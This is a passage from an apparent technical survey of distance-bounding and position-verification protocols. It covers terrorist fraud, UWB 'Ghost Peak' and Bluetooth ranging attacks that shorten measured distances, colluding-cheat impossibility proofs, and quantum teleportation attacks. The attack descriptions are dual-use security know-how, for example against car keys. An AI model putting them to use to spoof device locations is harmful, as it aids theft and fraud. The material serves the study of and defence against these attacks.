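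Distance hijacking works when a protocol doesn't securely tie the timed answers to the identity of the device that gave them. Suppose Alice's card is next to a reader and Bob is across town. Alice's card carries out the timed part of Brands and Chaum's protocol honestly. Bob then blocks the card's signature and sends his own signature on the same list of bits, so the reader concludes that Bob is nearby. The attack fails against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol because the timed answers come from a key that Alice's card shares with the reader and that Bob does not have.

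Terrorist fraud is much harder to prevent, and it always succeeds against both Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and Brands and Chaum's. In Hancke and Kuhn's, a distant prover can send both registers to an accomplice beside the verifier, and the accomplice can then answer every challenge correctly and on time. The registers are useless after that run, so the prover does not risk its key by sharing them. In Brands and Chaum's, the prover can send M to the accomplice, wait to hear which challenges came, and do the signing itself.

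The usual defence is to make this help expose the prover's private key. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* does this by tying the key to the bits that the prover uses in the timed exchange. In a simplified version, register 0 is a random string, and register 1 is the same string combined with the key by ⊕. One answer per round reveals nothing about the key, but anyone who has both registers can combine them to recover it.

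The prover could try to withhold a few bits of the key. If it gives the accomplice only one of the two possible answers in five of the rounds, the accomplice still succeeds with probability (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, but it can find the five missing bits by trying all 32 possibilities. Withholding 40 bits leaves about a trillion possibilities, but the chance of success falls to about one in 100,000.

This works only against a prover who wants to keep the key private. Ranganathan and colleagues note that every defence against terrorist fraud assumes that the prover does not reveal its long-term key. Anyone who has the key can do everything the prover can, so the verifier cannot tell the two apart by their answers. An owner who wants to hide a machine has no reason to guard a key that only proves where the machine is, so the verifier must rely on the hardware that holds the key to protect it.

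### Signals that take time to arrive

A real radio sends data in symbols, stretches of signal that each represent one or more bits and last for some time. So far we have treated each bit as arriving at a single instant. An ordinary contactless card sends its data so slowly that, by Hancke and Kuhn's estimate, timing its signal can resolve distances only to about a kilometre.

Receivers usually accept a symbol even if noise has distorted part of it. Attackers can exploit this tolerance with an early-detect, late-commit attack, which *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (Rezaee, Singelee and Preneel, 2020) describes. The attacker starts transmitting a symbol before knowing which one to send. Meanwhile, a good antenna lets the attacker recognise the genuine symbol from its first part. The attacker then shapes the rest of the transmission so strongly that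 the receiver reads the whole symbol correctly. The receiver therefore records an arrival time from before the attacker knew which symbol to send.

The verifier was wrong about when the information arrived. No information travelled faster than light. The hard bound avoids this error by counting the full duration of both symbols in T. This would add 300 metres to the bound with one-microsecond symbols, but only 60 centimetres with two-nanosecond pulses.

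Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio uses pulses of about that length, which is why phone and car makers have adopted it for wireless keys. But regulators limit its power, so a single short pulse is too weak to travel far. Many chips therefore use the high-rate mode of IEEE 802.15.4z, a 2020 standard. A ranging message in this mode can contain 4,096 weak pulses, in a pattern that the two devices generate from a shared 128-bit key. The receiver slides the expected pattern along the incoming signal to find where the two match best, rather than reading the pulses one by one.

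The strongest match may not be the direct signal. If a car key is in someone's pocket, the direct signal can be weaker than a reflection from a wall, which arrives later. The receiver therefore checks for a fainter match that arrived before the strongest one.

Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021), in *Ghost Peak*, used this search to reduce the distances that Apple, NXP and Qorvo chips measured. They placed a transmitter costing about $65 roughly 30 centimetres from a phone and, without knowing the secret pattern, sent random pulses on top of the genuine message. Occasionally the pulses resembled a faint early copy of the message, and the phone treated it as the direct signal.

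In one test, an iPhone displayed a distance of zero to an NXP chip 8 metres away. In another, two transmitters attacked a pair of iPhones 15 metres apart, and about 4.1% of the measurements over 25 minutes were too short. Across six pairings of devices, the attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 4.3%, and the largest reduction in measured distance was 12.45 metres. Without an attack, the measurements were usually off by 10 to 20 centimetres.

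An attacker cannot choose which measurement will be short, or by how much, but a car thief may need only one short measurement. The attack worked about once in 25 attempts, whereas guessing the 128-bit key would succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Leu and colleagues cite typical limits of one false acceptance in 2²⁰ (about a million) for entrance gates and one in 2⁴⁸ for mobile payments. They tested the chips with openly available settings, so car makers may have configured theirs more strictly. Apple's software also discards sudden jumps in distance for some apps, but not when the phone is communicating with another company's device.

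An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the chip's settings. *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024) reports 10,000 attacks of the same type on a Qorvo chip in each of two modes. In the weaker mode, 60.67% succeeded, compared with 0.3% in the other. When the devices varied their reply times at random, none of the attacks succeeded. This suggests a success rate below about 0.03%, but only for an attacker who does not adapt to the new timing.

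*FAST* (2024) used a statistical method that concentrates on rare cases to estimate attack success rates too small to measure by simple repetition. For another Qorvo product, the rates ranged from 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, to 2⁻¹²⁸, depending on the settings and the attack. A well-designed attack signal also got past the chip's extra consistency checks.

A stricter receiver, which looks back over a shorter time, gives an attacker less opportunity but is more likely to reject honest signals, such as those from a key in a pocket. Rezaee and colleagues try to improve security without losing reliability by hiding the pulses behind a secret random mask and having the receiver apply additional tests to each bit. They calculate that, in one configuration, this reduces an attacker's chance of success per bit from 0.5 to 0.0131. If the bits are independent, five rounds would reduce the attacker's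 chance to below one in 100 million.

### Ranging standards in 2025 and 2026

The ranging systems in phones and cars also rely more on the prover's honesty than a distance-bounding protocol does. In two-way ranging, the usual method, the prover measures how long it took to reply and reports this time to the other device, which subtracts it from the round trip. If the prover overstates the time by 100 nanoseconds, it appears 15 metres closer. Leu and colleagues conclude that a user has to trust both devices. Even a perfect version of such a system would protect two honest devices against outsiders, but would not limit how far away a dishonest prover could be.

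The reported time also introduces an error if the two devices' clocks run at different rates. If the reply takes a millisecond and the rates differ by ten parts in a million, the error is 10 nanoseconds, which changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres. Devices estimate the difference in rates and correct for it, or exchange further messages to cancel its effect. *Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023) examines how imperfect clocks can undermine the security of UWB ranging.

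IEEE has been preparing 802.15.4ab, a successor to the 2020 standard. IEEE 802.15's *Task Group 4ab (TG4ab)* lists more reliable "high-integrity ranging" among the group's aims. In October 2025 the FiRa Consortium, an industry group, announced in *Enhancements to boost UWB range, reliability, and data performance* that it would add the new features to its own specifications while keeping them compatible with existing devices. The draft IEEE standard was still going through ballots in January 2026 (IEEE 802.15, 2026). In June, Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks fourfold UWB range extension* reported that publication was expected later in the year.

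A new message format may not fix the weakness that Leu and colleagues found. The 2020 standard specifies what devices send but leaves each manufacturer to decide how its receivers determine when a message arrived. Manufacturers keep these methods secret, so outsiders can assess them only by attacking the chips. Leu and colleagues call for an open method that future standards could include.

The Wi-Fi standards IEEE 802.11az and 802.11bk include a secure ranging mode. It uses long symbols but fills them with fresh pseudorandom patterns, so seeing the beginning of a symbol does not reveal the rest. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) warns that this protection disappears if devices use a known key, reuse a counter or switch the secure patterns off. An attacker who knows the whole pattern can send it early and choose how much closer the device appears. The 802.11az standard notes that attacks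 create interference that a receiver could monitor, but there are still few practical methods for detecting it reliably.

Bluetooth's ranging system, Channel Sounding, uses narrow radio channels, which make its symbols long. In November 2025 Bluetooth's standards body disclosed an attack that amplifies parts of each symbol, and introduced a test that detects it. Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*, then described an attack that this test does not catch. It uses the same principle as the fast-light experiments. If x(t) is a smooth signal and x′(t) its slope, then

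x(t) + Δt·x′(t) ≈ x(t + Δt).

Adding Δt times a signal's current slope to its current value approximates the signal a moment Δt later, using only what has already arrived. A filter that does this makes the peaks come out early. The attacker doesn't need to recognise any symbols or know any keys.

In a detailed simulation, the filter moved the apparent arrival time forward by about 61 nanoseconds, and it also worked on noisy signals. Applying it in both directions reduces the measured distance by about 18 metres. Anliker and colleagues tried the three detection tests that the Bluetooth specification suggests, but the attack looked so much like noise that a strict setting would also have rejected many legitimate messages. They then built the filter from commercial components and found that it reduced the measured distance by around 20 metres for signals one megahertz wide.

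The bench test sent computer-generated signals through the circuit and into a simulated receiver. A working attack would also have to follow Bluetooth's rapid channel switching and convert signals between frequencies with almost no delay. Anliker and colleagues regard the channel switching as an engineering challenge, not a lasting protection. Wider channels or sharper transitions between symbols would make the filter less effective but would use the radio spectrum less efficiently.

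### Proofs with the light limit as an axiom

Protocols can fail even when the radio works perfectly. People often overlook such failures, so researchers use software to check every possible sequence of messages.

The standard model comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Their attacker controls the network and can read, block, alter and replay any message, but cannot break the cryptography. In its usual form the model has no distances, and the attacker can be everywhere at once. David Basin and colleagues added places and times, and a rule that applies to attackers as well as honest parties. If A sends a message at time t_A and B receives it at time t_B, then

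t_B ≥ t_A + |AB|/c,

where |AB| is the distance between them. The software takes this rule as an axiom, an assumption that it does not try to prove.

If the prover received the challenge and then sent the answer, the distance bound follows as before. The difficult part is proving that the prover must have done this whenever the verifier accepts, whatever the attacker does and however many other runs of the protocol are under way. This amounts to proving that the protocol satisfies the freshness and identity premises. Basin and colleagues proved this for several protocols in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

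Other software searches for attacks automatically. In *Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols*, Malladi, Bruhadeshwar and Kothapalli (2010) assign a time to every step, including the travel of each message. They calculate how long the timed part takes when nobody interferes, and then search for a run in which the verifier measures a shorter time.

One of their examples is a simple protocol in which the prover echoes the verifier's random number and then signs it. An attacker near the verifier can echo the number immediately and forward it to the distant prover, which signs it as usual. A distant attacker can also wait for a nearby honest prover to echo the number, then send its own signature. This second attack later became known as distance hijacking.

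Sjouke Mauw and colleagues showed in 2018 that the software can check the order of events, without clocks or a map. It checks whether, in every run the verifier accepts, the prover did something after the challenge went out and before the answer came back. They proved that this condition is equivalent to the distance bound in their model. General-purpose tools such as Tamarin can check it, and Mauw and colleagues used this method to find unreported attacks on two recently published protocols. The condition is weaker when the prover is dishonest, because dishonest parties can share keys and so an action by any of them is enough. A protocol can therefore pass and still be open to terrorist fraud.

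*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (Jangid, Engelmann and Lin, 2026) uses Tamarin to study how Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices reconnect. A stranger can relay messages between a phone and a distant household speaker, and the phone's response shows whether the two belong together. Jangid and colleagues add a distance-bounding check to block the relay and verify the new design, including its distance-bounding property. Reconnecting took 80 to 125 milliseconds in their prototype, a figure that assumes engineers can make the distance check fast enough.

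These proofs leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. The models usually treat a random challenge as impossible to guess, so the probabilities (1/2)ⁿ and (3/4)ⁿ have to be calculated separately. They assume the verifier's clock is right. They also treat a message as a single event that either has or has not arrived, so they cannot represent an attacker who acts on half a symbol or a receiver that mistakes noise for an early signal. Leu and colleagues point to message time-of-arrival codes, which formally define what it means to measure an arrival time securely, as an attempt to close this last gap.

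## Proving a position with ordinary messages

A distance bound shows only that a device is somewhere inside a circle around the verifier. If a verifier in Singapore gets a correct answer within one millisecond, the device is at most 150 kilometres away, and that circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Position verification tests the stronger claim that the device is at a particular place, and it requires more than one verifier.

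### Three verifiers around one device

*Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) describes verifiable multilateration, which combines distance bounds from at least three verifiers. Each verifier runs a distance-bounding protocol with the prover. A central authority then finds the point that best fits the measured distances. It accepts this point as the prover's position if the point lies inside a triangle formed by three verifiers and agrees with every measured distance to within a set tolerance.

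The method works because a prover can lengthen a measured distance by waiting but cannot shorten one. For example, two verifiers are on a straight road at 0 and 300 metres, and a prover at 100 metres claims to be at 150. The prover can appear to be 150 metres from the first verifier by waiting 333 nanoseconds before it answers. But it is 200 metres from the second verifier and must also appear to be 150 metres away, so even an immediate answer arrives 333 nanoseconds too late.

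The same thing happens in a triangle. Suppose the prover is at P but claims to be at Q, inside the triangle. Because Q is inside, at least one corner lies on the line through Q perpendicular to PQ, or on the side of that line away from P. The verifier at that corner is further from P than from Q, so the prover would have to make its distance to that verifier seem shorter than it is. This is true whether P is inside or outside the triangle.

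The method works only if the claimed position is inside the region the verifiers enclose. On the road, a prover at 350 metres can pretend to be at 400 by delaying its replies, because 400 is further from both verifiers. In three dimensions, the method needs four verifiers at the corners of a triangular pyramid.

A cheating prover can shift its apparent position by as much as the tolerance without being detected. Čapkun and Hubaux set the tolerance at three standard deviations of the position error. From published tests of ultra-wideband equipment at up to 50 metres, they calculate that the standard deviation is less than half a metre near the middle of the triangle and up to about a metre near the verifiers. A smaller tolerance would reject more honest provers.

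This assumes that one device answers all three verifiers. Čapkun and Hubaux describe an attacker who copies the device, including its key, and puts one copy next to each verifier. Each copy can appear to be at any greater distance from its verifier by delaying its reply, so together the copies can imitate a single device anywhere in the triangle.

### Colluding cheats

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that no protocol can avoid this weakness in the Vanilla model, where the prover holds no secret and only its position distinguishes it from anyone else. In this model, everyone knows where the verifiers are, and both the verifiers and the cheats can communicate secretly among themselves.

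In the road example, the attack uses two cheats, one at 100 metres and one at 200, with nobody at the claimed position of 150 metres. At time zero, the verifier at 0 metres sends a random challenge x, and the verifier at 300 metres sends a random challenge y. The correct answer depends on both challenges.

| Time | Honest prover at 150 m | Cheat at 100 m | Cheat at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 ns | | Gets x, sends a copy to the other cheat | Gets y, sends a copy to the other cheat |
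| 500 ns | Gets x and y, answers both verifiers | | |
| 667 ns | | Gets y, answers the verifier at 0 | Gets x, answers the verifier at 300 |
| 1,000 ns | Answer reaches both verifiers | Answer reaches the verifier at 0 | Answer reaches the verifier at 300 |

The cheats start their answers 167 nanoseconds later than an honest prover would, but each is 50 metres closer to the verifier it answers, so the answers arrive exactly on time. Because the answers are also correct, the verifiers cannot tell that nobody is at 150 metres.

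Both distance bounds are still true, because something within 150 metres of each verifier answered it. But the timing does not show that the same device answered both, so it is a mistake to conclude that one did.

The general proof places the cheats on a sphere of radius r around the claimed place, small enough that no verifier is inside it. One cheat sits where the straight line from each verifier crosses the sphere. Let α = r/c, the time light takes to get from the sphere to its centre. A cheat receives its verifier's message α before an honest prover would. It sends a copy to every other cheat, and holds back the copy for a cheat at distance s by

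2α − s/c.

This delay is never negative, because two points on the sphere are at most 2r apart. The cheat also keeps a copy of the message and waits 2α before using it. Every cheat therefore starts work on every message exactly α after an honest prover would have. Each runs the honest prover's program and sends the output only to the verifier on its own line. That verifier is r closer to the cheat than to the claimed place, so the answer arrives on time. If the program makes random choices, the cheats can agree on them beforehand.

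The cheats only copy, wait, relay and do what an honest prover would do, so no protocol that uses ordinary messages can stop them. Longer challenges and extra rounds make no difference, and each extra verifier requires at most one extra cheat. Harder calculations and computational assumptions don't help either, because the cheats never have to solve a problem that the honest prover does not.

Behera and Goyal (2026), in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification*, still take the theorem as their starting point. The theorem covers ordinary information, which anyone can copy, and does not apply directly to quantum messages, which a cheat cannot in general copy. Liu, Liu and Qian (2021), in *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification*, show that, under a computational assumption, even ordinary messages can be enough if the prover has a quantum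 computer. If the prover has only an ordinary computer, the verifier has to assume something more about the prover, the cheats or its own equipment.

### Assuming that nobody helps

A verifier can assume that the prover has no helpers in the right places, and under that assumption verifiable multilateration is secure. Whether the assumption holds depends on the adversary's resources and motives. It is often unsafe, since a few radios cost little compared with the value of a stolen car or a diverted shipment. Adding verifiers raises the cost of an attack slowly. Chandran and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the number of cheaters has a fixed limit, as long as that limit can depend on the number of verifiers.

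Another possibility is to keep helpers away from the signals. Cowperthwaite, Kent and Pitalúa-García (2023), in *Towards practical quantum position verification*, point out that position verification would be trivial over channels that no adversary could reach, because the parties could exchange messages and time them. But the channels would have to be nearly straight and might be 10 to 100,000 kilometres long. Guarding them is an engineering problem that the speed of light does not help solve.

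### Hidden verifiers

The cheats in the proof have to know where the verifiers are. *Securing Localization With Hidden and Mobile Base Stations* (2006) suggests using stations whose positions are secret or changing. Suppose a silent station is listening at 120 metres along the road. An honest prover's answer would pass it at 600 nanoseconds. Neither cheat can answer before 667 nanoseconds, so no answer reaches the station until 733 nanoseconds, and the station detects the fraud. If the cheats knew about this station, they could move the first cheat to between 120 and 150 metres and answer it on time.

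This protection also depends on a secret, the locations of the hidden stations, which the verifier keeps rather than the prover. A station that only listens is hard to find, but cheats can learn something about where it is from each acceptance or rejection. Chandran and colleagues report explicit attacks on these protocols in the common case where the prover learns whether each attempt succeeded. Moving the stations between attempts would make this information out of date, but the verifier would then have to know their changing positions accurately and trust everyone who knows where they will go next. Keeping the locations secret depends on how the system is run, and an informer could reveal them as easily as a clever calculation could.

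### More data than a cheat can keep

Chandran and colleagues propose a different solution, in which a verifier broadcasts more random data than the cheats can store. On the road, the verifier at 0 sends a very long random string X, and the verifier at 300 sends a short random key K. X and K meet at 150 metres. In the simplest version, K specifies which bits of X to read. The prover reads these bits as X goes past, without having to store the rest, and sends them to the verifier at 0.

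A cheat at 100 metres receives X at 333 nanoseconds but does not get K until 667, when it must answer immediately. It has to store all of X until then because it does not know which bits it will need. A cheat at 200 metres gets K early but does not receive X until 667 nanoseconds, so its answer would not reach the verifier at 0 until 1,333. The speed of light therefore rules out cheats beyond the claimed position, but a limit on storage is needed to rule out those in front of it.

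If the cheats can keep only part of the information in X, their chance of producing the right answer can be made negligible, however many there are and however much computing power they have. In three dimensions, one verifier sends a key and the other three send long strings. The prover uses the key on the first string to get a key for the second, and so on, and returns the last result to all four verifiers.

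This assumes a limit on the cheats' resources, and the limit covers more than memory chips. A cheat at 100 metres has to hold X for only 333 nanoseconds, which is how long a 67-metre coil of glass fibre delays a light signal. Two cheats could also store X by reflecting it back and forth between them. Chandran and colleagues rule out both methods by applying the limit to everything the cheats extract from X, including what they send each other. In the full version of the paper, they call this setting the bounded retrieval model.

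The cheat may not have to store much data, either. K determines which bits it needs, so it has to store only the part of X that passes before K arrives. If the verifier sends a trillion bits per second, this comes to about 333,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes, which would fit on any phone. The hard part is recording the data that fast. Chandran and colleagues consider the assumption plausible because the verifiers can broadcast on many frequencies at once. An adversary with better receivers could overcome this difficulty without any new idea, but as in any timed test, it would need to have them when the test takes place.

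The proofs also assume that the cheat does not compute joint functions of its inputs. A cheat that receives several strings at once may extract something from each, but may not combine them and keep a summary of the result. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) points out this assumption and describes it as a strong additional restriction. A cheat could violate it without exceeding the storage limit. The proofs would then no longer apply, although the cheat would not necessarily have a successful attack.

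### A secret inside the device

The other main solution is to give the prover a secret that the cheats do not have. *Quantum Tagging* (Kent, Munro and Spiller, 2010) considers a tag, a small device fixed to an object, that can hold no secrets because an adversary can inspect its interior. Cheats can copy and broadcast ordinary challenges to such a tag, so the paper concentrates on quantum ones. In *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data*, Kent (2010) then lets the tag hold a secret string of random bits, which makes ordinary challenges and answers enough.

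1. The verifiers and the tag share a long random key, divided into blocks of four bits, numbered 0 to 3.
2. In each round, one verifier sends a random bit a and the other a random bit b, timed to reach the tag together.
3. The tag immediately sends both verifiers bit number 2a + b of the current block. It never releases the other three.
4. The verifiers check the bit and its arrival times.

The two cheats on the road can still both have a and b by 667 nanoseconds, but they don't have the key. If the tag is switched off, they can only guess the answer, with a one in two chance of being right.

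Suppose instead that the cheats have moved the tag to 100 metres and can control what it receives. To answer the verifier at 300 metres on time, the tag has to reply at 333 nanoseconds, before b reaches it. The cheats can send it a guess at b. Half the time the guess is wrong, and the tag then releases the wrong bit and will never release the right one, so the cheats have to guess the right bit too. They pass each round with probability 3/4, the same as an accomplice in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol who queries a card before the verifier's challenge arrives.

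In Kent's three-dimensional scheme, four verifiers query the tag separately, each using its own part of the key. This is essentially verifiable multilateration with a tag that keeps its key secret, and that secrecy defeats the colluding cheats.

In a practical version by Cowperthwaite and colleagues, the tag and each verifier share a fresh 62-bit string for every round. The verifier sends the first 31 bits as a query, and the tag returns the other 31 only if the query is correct. A cheat must guess either the query, to extract the answer early, or the answer itself. The chance of success is about one in a billion per round, even with a quantum computer.

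Cowperthwaite and colleagues estimate that a current chip could check a query and reply in about 10 nanoseconds, which would leave the tag's position uncertain by about 3 metres. With hardware from a 2016 experiment, the uncertainty would be 264 metres.

With four verifiers and a round every millisecond, the tag uses up about 500,000 key bits per second, or more than 5 gigabytes a day. Kent and his colleagues would replenish the supply by quantum key distribution, a way of sharing new keys over a quantum link. A tag could instead compute a long key from a short one, as Hancke and Kuhn's cards do, but its security would then depend on limits to an attacker's computing power.

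The method also needs the verifiers' clocks to agree. Many such systems synchronise their clocks by GPS, which an adversary can spoof. Cowperthwaite and colleagues suggest synchronising the clocks in one secure laboratory and then carrying them to the verifiers, repeating this often enough to correct for drift. Verifiable multilateration depends less on synchronised clocks, because each verifier times its own round trip.

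Whether the tag can keep its secret depends on engineering. Kent calls it "a significant empirical question" in any given case, and argues that cryptography is useless if nobody can keep information secure anywhere. But the tag may be harder to protect than the verifiers, since it is a small object in someone else's hands and they may be well-guarded buildings. Čapkun and Hubaux acknowledge that tamper-proof hardware has limits, and suggest that verifiers could also recognise each device by small peculiarities in its radio signal, as mobile phone networks do to detect cloned phones. This defence also depends on engineering, because a cheat could try to imitate those peculiarities.

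The adversary must also be unable to change what the tag has stored. In the 62-bit scheme, the tag stops answering after a single wrong query. An adversary who can erase the tag's record of wrong queries and of the current round can keep guessing the query for a future round. At one guess per microsecond, trying every 31-bit query would take about 36 minutes.

Fujii's one-way scheme, which relies on a tamper-proof clock in the device, also withstands colluding helpers. The device calculates its position from broadcasts, which the helpers can delay but cannot make arrive early. Because one clock times all the broadcasts, the helpers cannot divide the work as they do when each answers a different verifier.

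A tag that keeps its secret proves only its own location. Cowperthwaite and colleagues point out that an adversary can detach the tag from an object, leave it answering in the expected place and take the object away. Frequent questioning limits how far the tag can move unnoticed. A tag that answers every microsecond cannot move more than 300 metres between answers, because nothing travels faster than light. If the verifiers also assume that nobody can move the tag faster than sound, questioning it every millisecond reduces the limit to about 30 centimetres. Neither limit applies to the object once the tag is detached, so the verifiers must rely on the strength of the attachment.

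## Proving a position with quantum messages

The two cheats on the road succeed because they can copy the challenges and share them. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and in 2002 Adrian Kent began to study whether verifiers could defeat the cheats by sending single quantum particles. Verifiers can do this, but only if the cheats don't have enough entanglement, another quantum resource.

### Messages that nobody can copy

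A qubit is the smallest unit of quantum information. A single photon can carry one in its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. The state of a qubit is

|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩,

where |0⟩ might stand for horizontal polarisation and |1⟩ for vertical, and |a|² + |b|² = 1. A measurement does not reveal a and b. It gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², and leaves the photon in the state that matches the result.

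Whoever measures the photon can choose another pair of directions, called a basis. Photons polarised along the two diagonals are in the states |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A diagonal measurement distinguishes these two perfectly but gives a random result for |0⟩ or |1⟩. The states |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩ are called the BB84 states, after a 1984 scheme by Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for sharing secret keys. Someone who receives one of these states without knowing its basis cannot reliably identify it.

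Copying does not help. Suppose a machine turned |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations act on each term of a sum separately, so the machine would turn |+⟩ into (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. Two copies of |+⟩ would be (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2, which is a different state. A machine that copies one basis correctly therefore fails on the other, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

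Kent and colleagues describe a simple protocol based on it. The verifiers are again at 0 and 300 metres, and the prover claims to be at 150 metres.

1. The verifier at 0 sends a qubit in a random state and the verifier at 300 sends a random bit, timed to reach 150 metres together at 500 nanoseconds.
2. The bit names one of the two verifiers, and the prover immediately sends the qubit to that verifier.
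3. The named verifier checks that the qubit arrives by 1,000 nanoseconds and is still in the state that was sent.

The cheat at 100 metres gets the qubit at 333 nanoseconds but does not learn the bit until 667. If it keeps the qubit until then, it can return it to the verifier at 0 on time, but the qubit cannot reach the verifier at 300 until 1,333. If it forwards the qubit to the other cheat at once, only the verifier at 300 can get it on time. If each cheat had a perfect copy, they would always succeed. Without perfect copies, they can guess which verifier should get the qubit, and if they guess wrongly they can return a random qubit, which passes the check half the time. This gives them a 3/4 chance of passing each round. Imperfect copies can do better than guessing but still sometimes fail, so enough rounds should expose the cheats.

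Kent and colleagues call this the naive security argument. It is valid only if the information in a qubit must follow a single path, and teleportation shows that it need not.

### The attack with one entangled pair

Teleportation moves the state of a qubit to another place without sending the qubit. It uses a Bell pair, two qubits in the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. Call the qubit to be moved 1, and the halves of the pair 2 and 3. Qubits 1 and 2 are in the same place and qubit 3 is far away. The state of all three can be rewritten as

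½ ( |B₁⟩|ψ⟩ + |B₂⟩Z|ψ⟩ + |B₃⟩X|ψ⟩ + |B₄⟩XZ|ψ⟩ ),

where B₁ to B₄ are four states of qubits 1 and 2 that a joint measurement can tell apart, and the second factor in each term is the state of qubit 3. X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, and Z changes the sign of |1⟩. The measurement gives each of the four results with equal probability. It leaves qubit 3 in the state |ψ⟩, except for a known change that depends on the result.

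Two ordinary bits are enough to identify which change occurred, and whoever holds qubit 3 can then undo it. The measurement destroys the original state and uses up the Bell pair, so it makes no copy. Until the two bits arrive, qubit 3 looks completely random, as the no-communication theorem requires.

If the cheats share one Bell pair, they can break the protocol as follows.

| Time | Cheat at 100 m | Cheat at 200 m |
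|---|---|---|
| 333 ns | Gets the qubit, teleports it, sends the two bits to the other cheat and keeps a copy of them | Gets the instruction; keeps its half of the pair if the instruction names the verifier at 300, and otherwise sends that half to the other cheat |
| 667 ns | If the half has arrived, undoes the change and sends the qubit to the verifier at 0 | If it kept the half, gets the two bits, undoes the change and sends the qubit to the verifier at 300 |
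| 1,000 ns | Qubit reaches the verifier at 0 | Qubit reaches the verifier at 300 |

The cheat at 200 metres can send the qubit in the right direction without repairing it first. The repair instructions are ordinary bits, so both cheats can have them. The attack always succeeds and uses one Bell pair per round.

### The general attack

In 2004 Kent and his collaborators applied for a patent on a protocol that proved insecure, and they did not publish their work in a journal until later. In May 2010 Chandran, Fehr and colleagues reported in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that quantum messages made position verification unconditionally secure. Their proof tacitly assumed that the cheaters shared no entanglement beforehand. That summer, Kent and colleagues showed that cheaters who do share entanglement can use teleportation to break the protocol. They also proposed variations that this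 attack could not break.

That September, *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) proved that cheats with enough shared entanglement can break every quantum protocol of this kind, including the variations. The May paper's five researchers wrote it with Harry Buhrman and Christian Schaffner.

Their simplest example uses a BB84 state. One verifier sends the qubit and the other sends its basis. The prover measures the qubit in that basis and sends the resulting bit to both verifiers. To attack this scheme, the first cheat teleports the qubit to the second, who already knows the basis and measures straight away. Teleportation may change the qubit by X, Z or both, but these changes can only flip the measured bit, and the cheats can tell from the two teleportation bits whether it was flipped. After exchanging their results once, both cheats know the right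 answer in time.

For a more complicated calculation, the cheats usually can't correct the result afterwards, because the calculation turns a simple change in the input into a complicated change in the output. Building on work by Lev Vaidman, Buhrman and colleagues have the cheats teleport the qubits back and forth many times without waiting to hear each other's results. The cheats prepare separate Bell pairs for the different possible results. Each cheat ends up with its part of the output, apart from changes that both can work out after one exchange of ordinary messages. The cheats can make the chance of failure as small as they like, but the number of Bell pairs they need grows doubly exponentially with the size of the messages, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

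Salman Beigi and Robert König reduced the entanglement needed to a single exponential by using port-based teleportation. The cheats share many entangled pairs, and the state appears almost intact in one of the second cheat's qubits, or ports. The second cheat does not yet know which port, so it performs the calculation on all of them. When the first cheat's message arrives, the second cheat keeps the result from the correct port and discards the rest. *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) reports their result that a number of Bell pairs exponential in the size of the messages is enough to break any such protocol.

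This rules out a protocol that is secure against cheats with unlimited entanglement, at least when the number of possible messages is finite. But *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) stresses that the general attacks need an astronomical number of entangled pairs even if the honest prover handles only a small quantum state. Verifiers may therefore still be safe from any cheat that could exist in practice. To know this, they need a proof of the minimum number of pairs that any attack requires, because an attack that needs fewer pairs than the published ones may exist.

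### How much entanglement an attack needs

The BB84 protocol is secure if the cheats share no entanglement at the start of each round. A cheat that measures the qubit halfway between the two bases gets the right bit with probability cos²(π/8), or about 85%, and can send it to its partner in time. Buhrman and colleagues proved that no strategy without entanglement can succeed more than about 89% of the time. At that rate, the cheats' chance of passing 119 rounds is below one in a million, whatever their computing power. Buhrman and colleagues concede, however, that assuming no entanglement may be unrealistic.

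Sending n qubits at once increases the size of the shared quantum state that cheats need. They can teleport all n qubits with n Bell pairs, and a later proof shows that they fail if their shared state is smaller than about 0.22n qubits. The honest parties must also handle n qubits, so they need about the same quantum equipment as the cheats.

A better protocol requires cheaters to use many qubits while the prover handles only one. The first verifier sends a string x of n ordinary bits, and the second sends another n-bit string, y. The prover computes a public function f(x, y) to find out which basis to use or, in the returning protocol, where to send the qubit. Ordinary bits are easy to send, but neither cheater knows both strings when it has to act on the qubit.

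The garden-hose game describes one family of attacks on the returning protocol. Two neighbours have pipes running between their gardens, and one neighbour has a tap. Each uses hoses to join pipe ends in their own garden, one choosing the connections based only on x and the other based only on y. The value of f(x, y) determines which garden the water must come out in. Each pipe represents a Bell pair, and joining two pipe ends represents teleporting the qubit from one pair to the next. Some functions need only a few pipes, so the verifiers have to choose f carefully.

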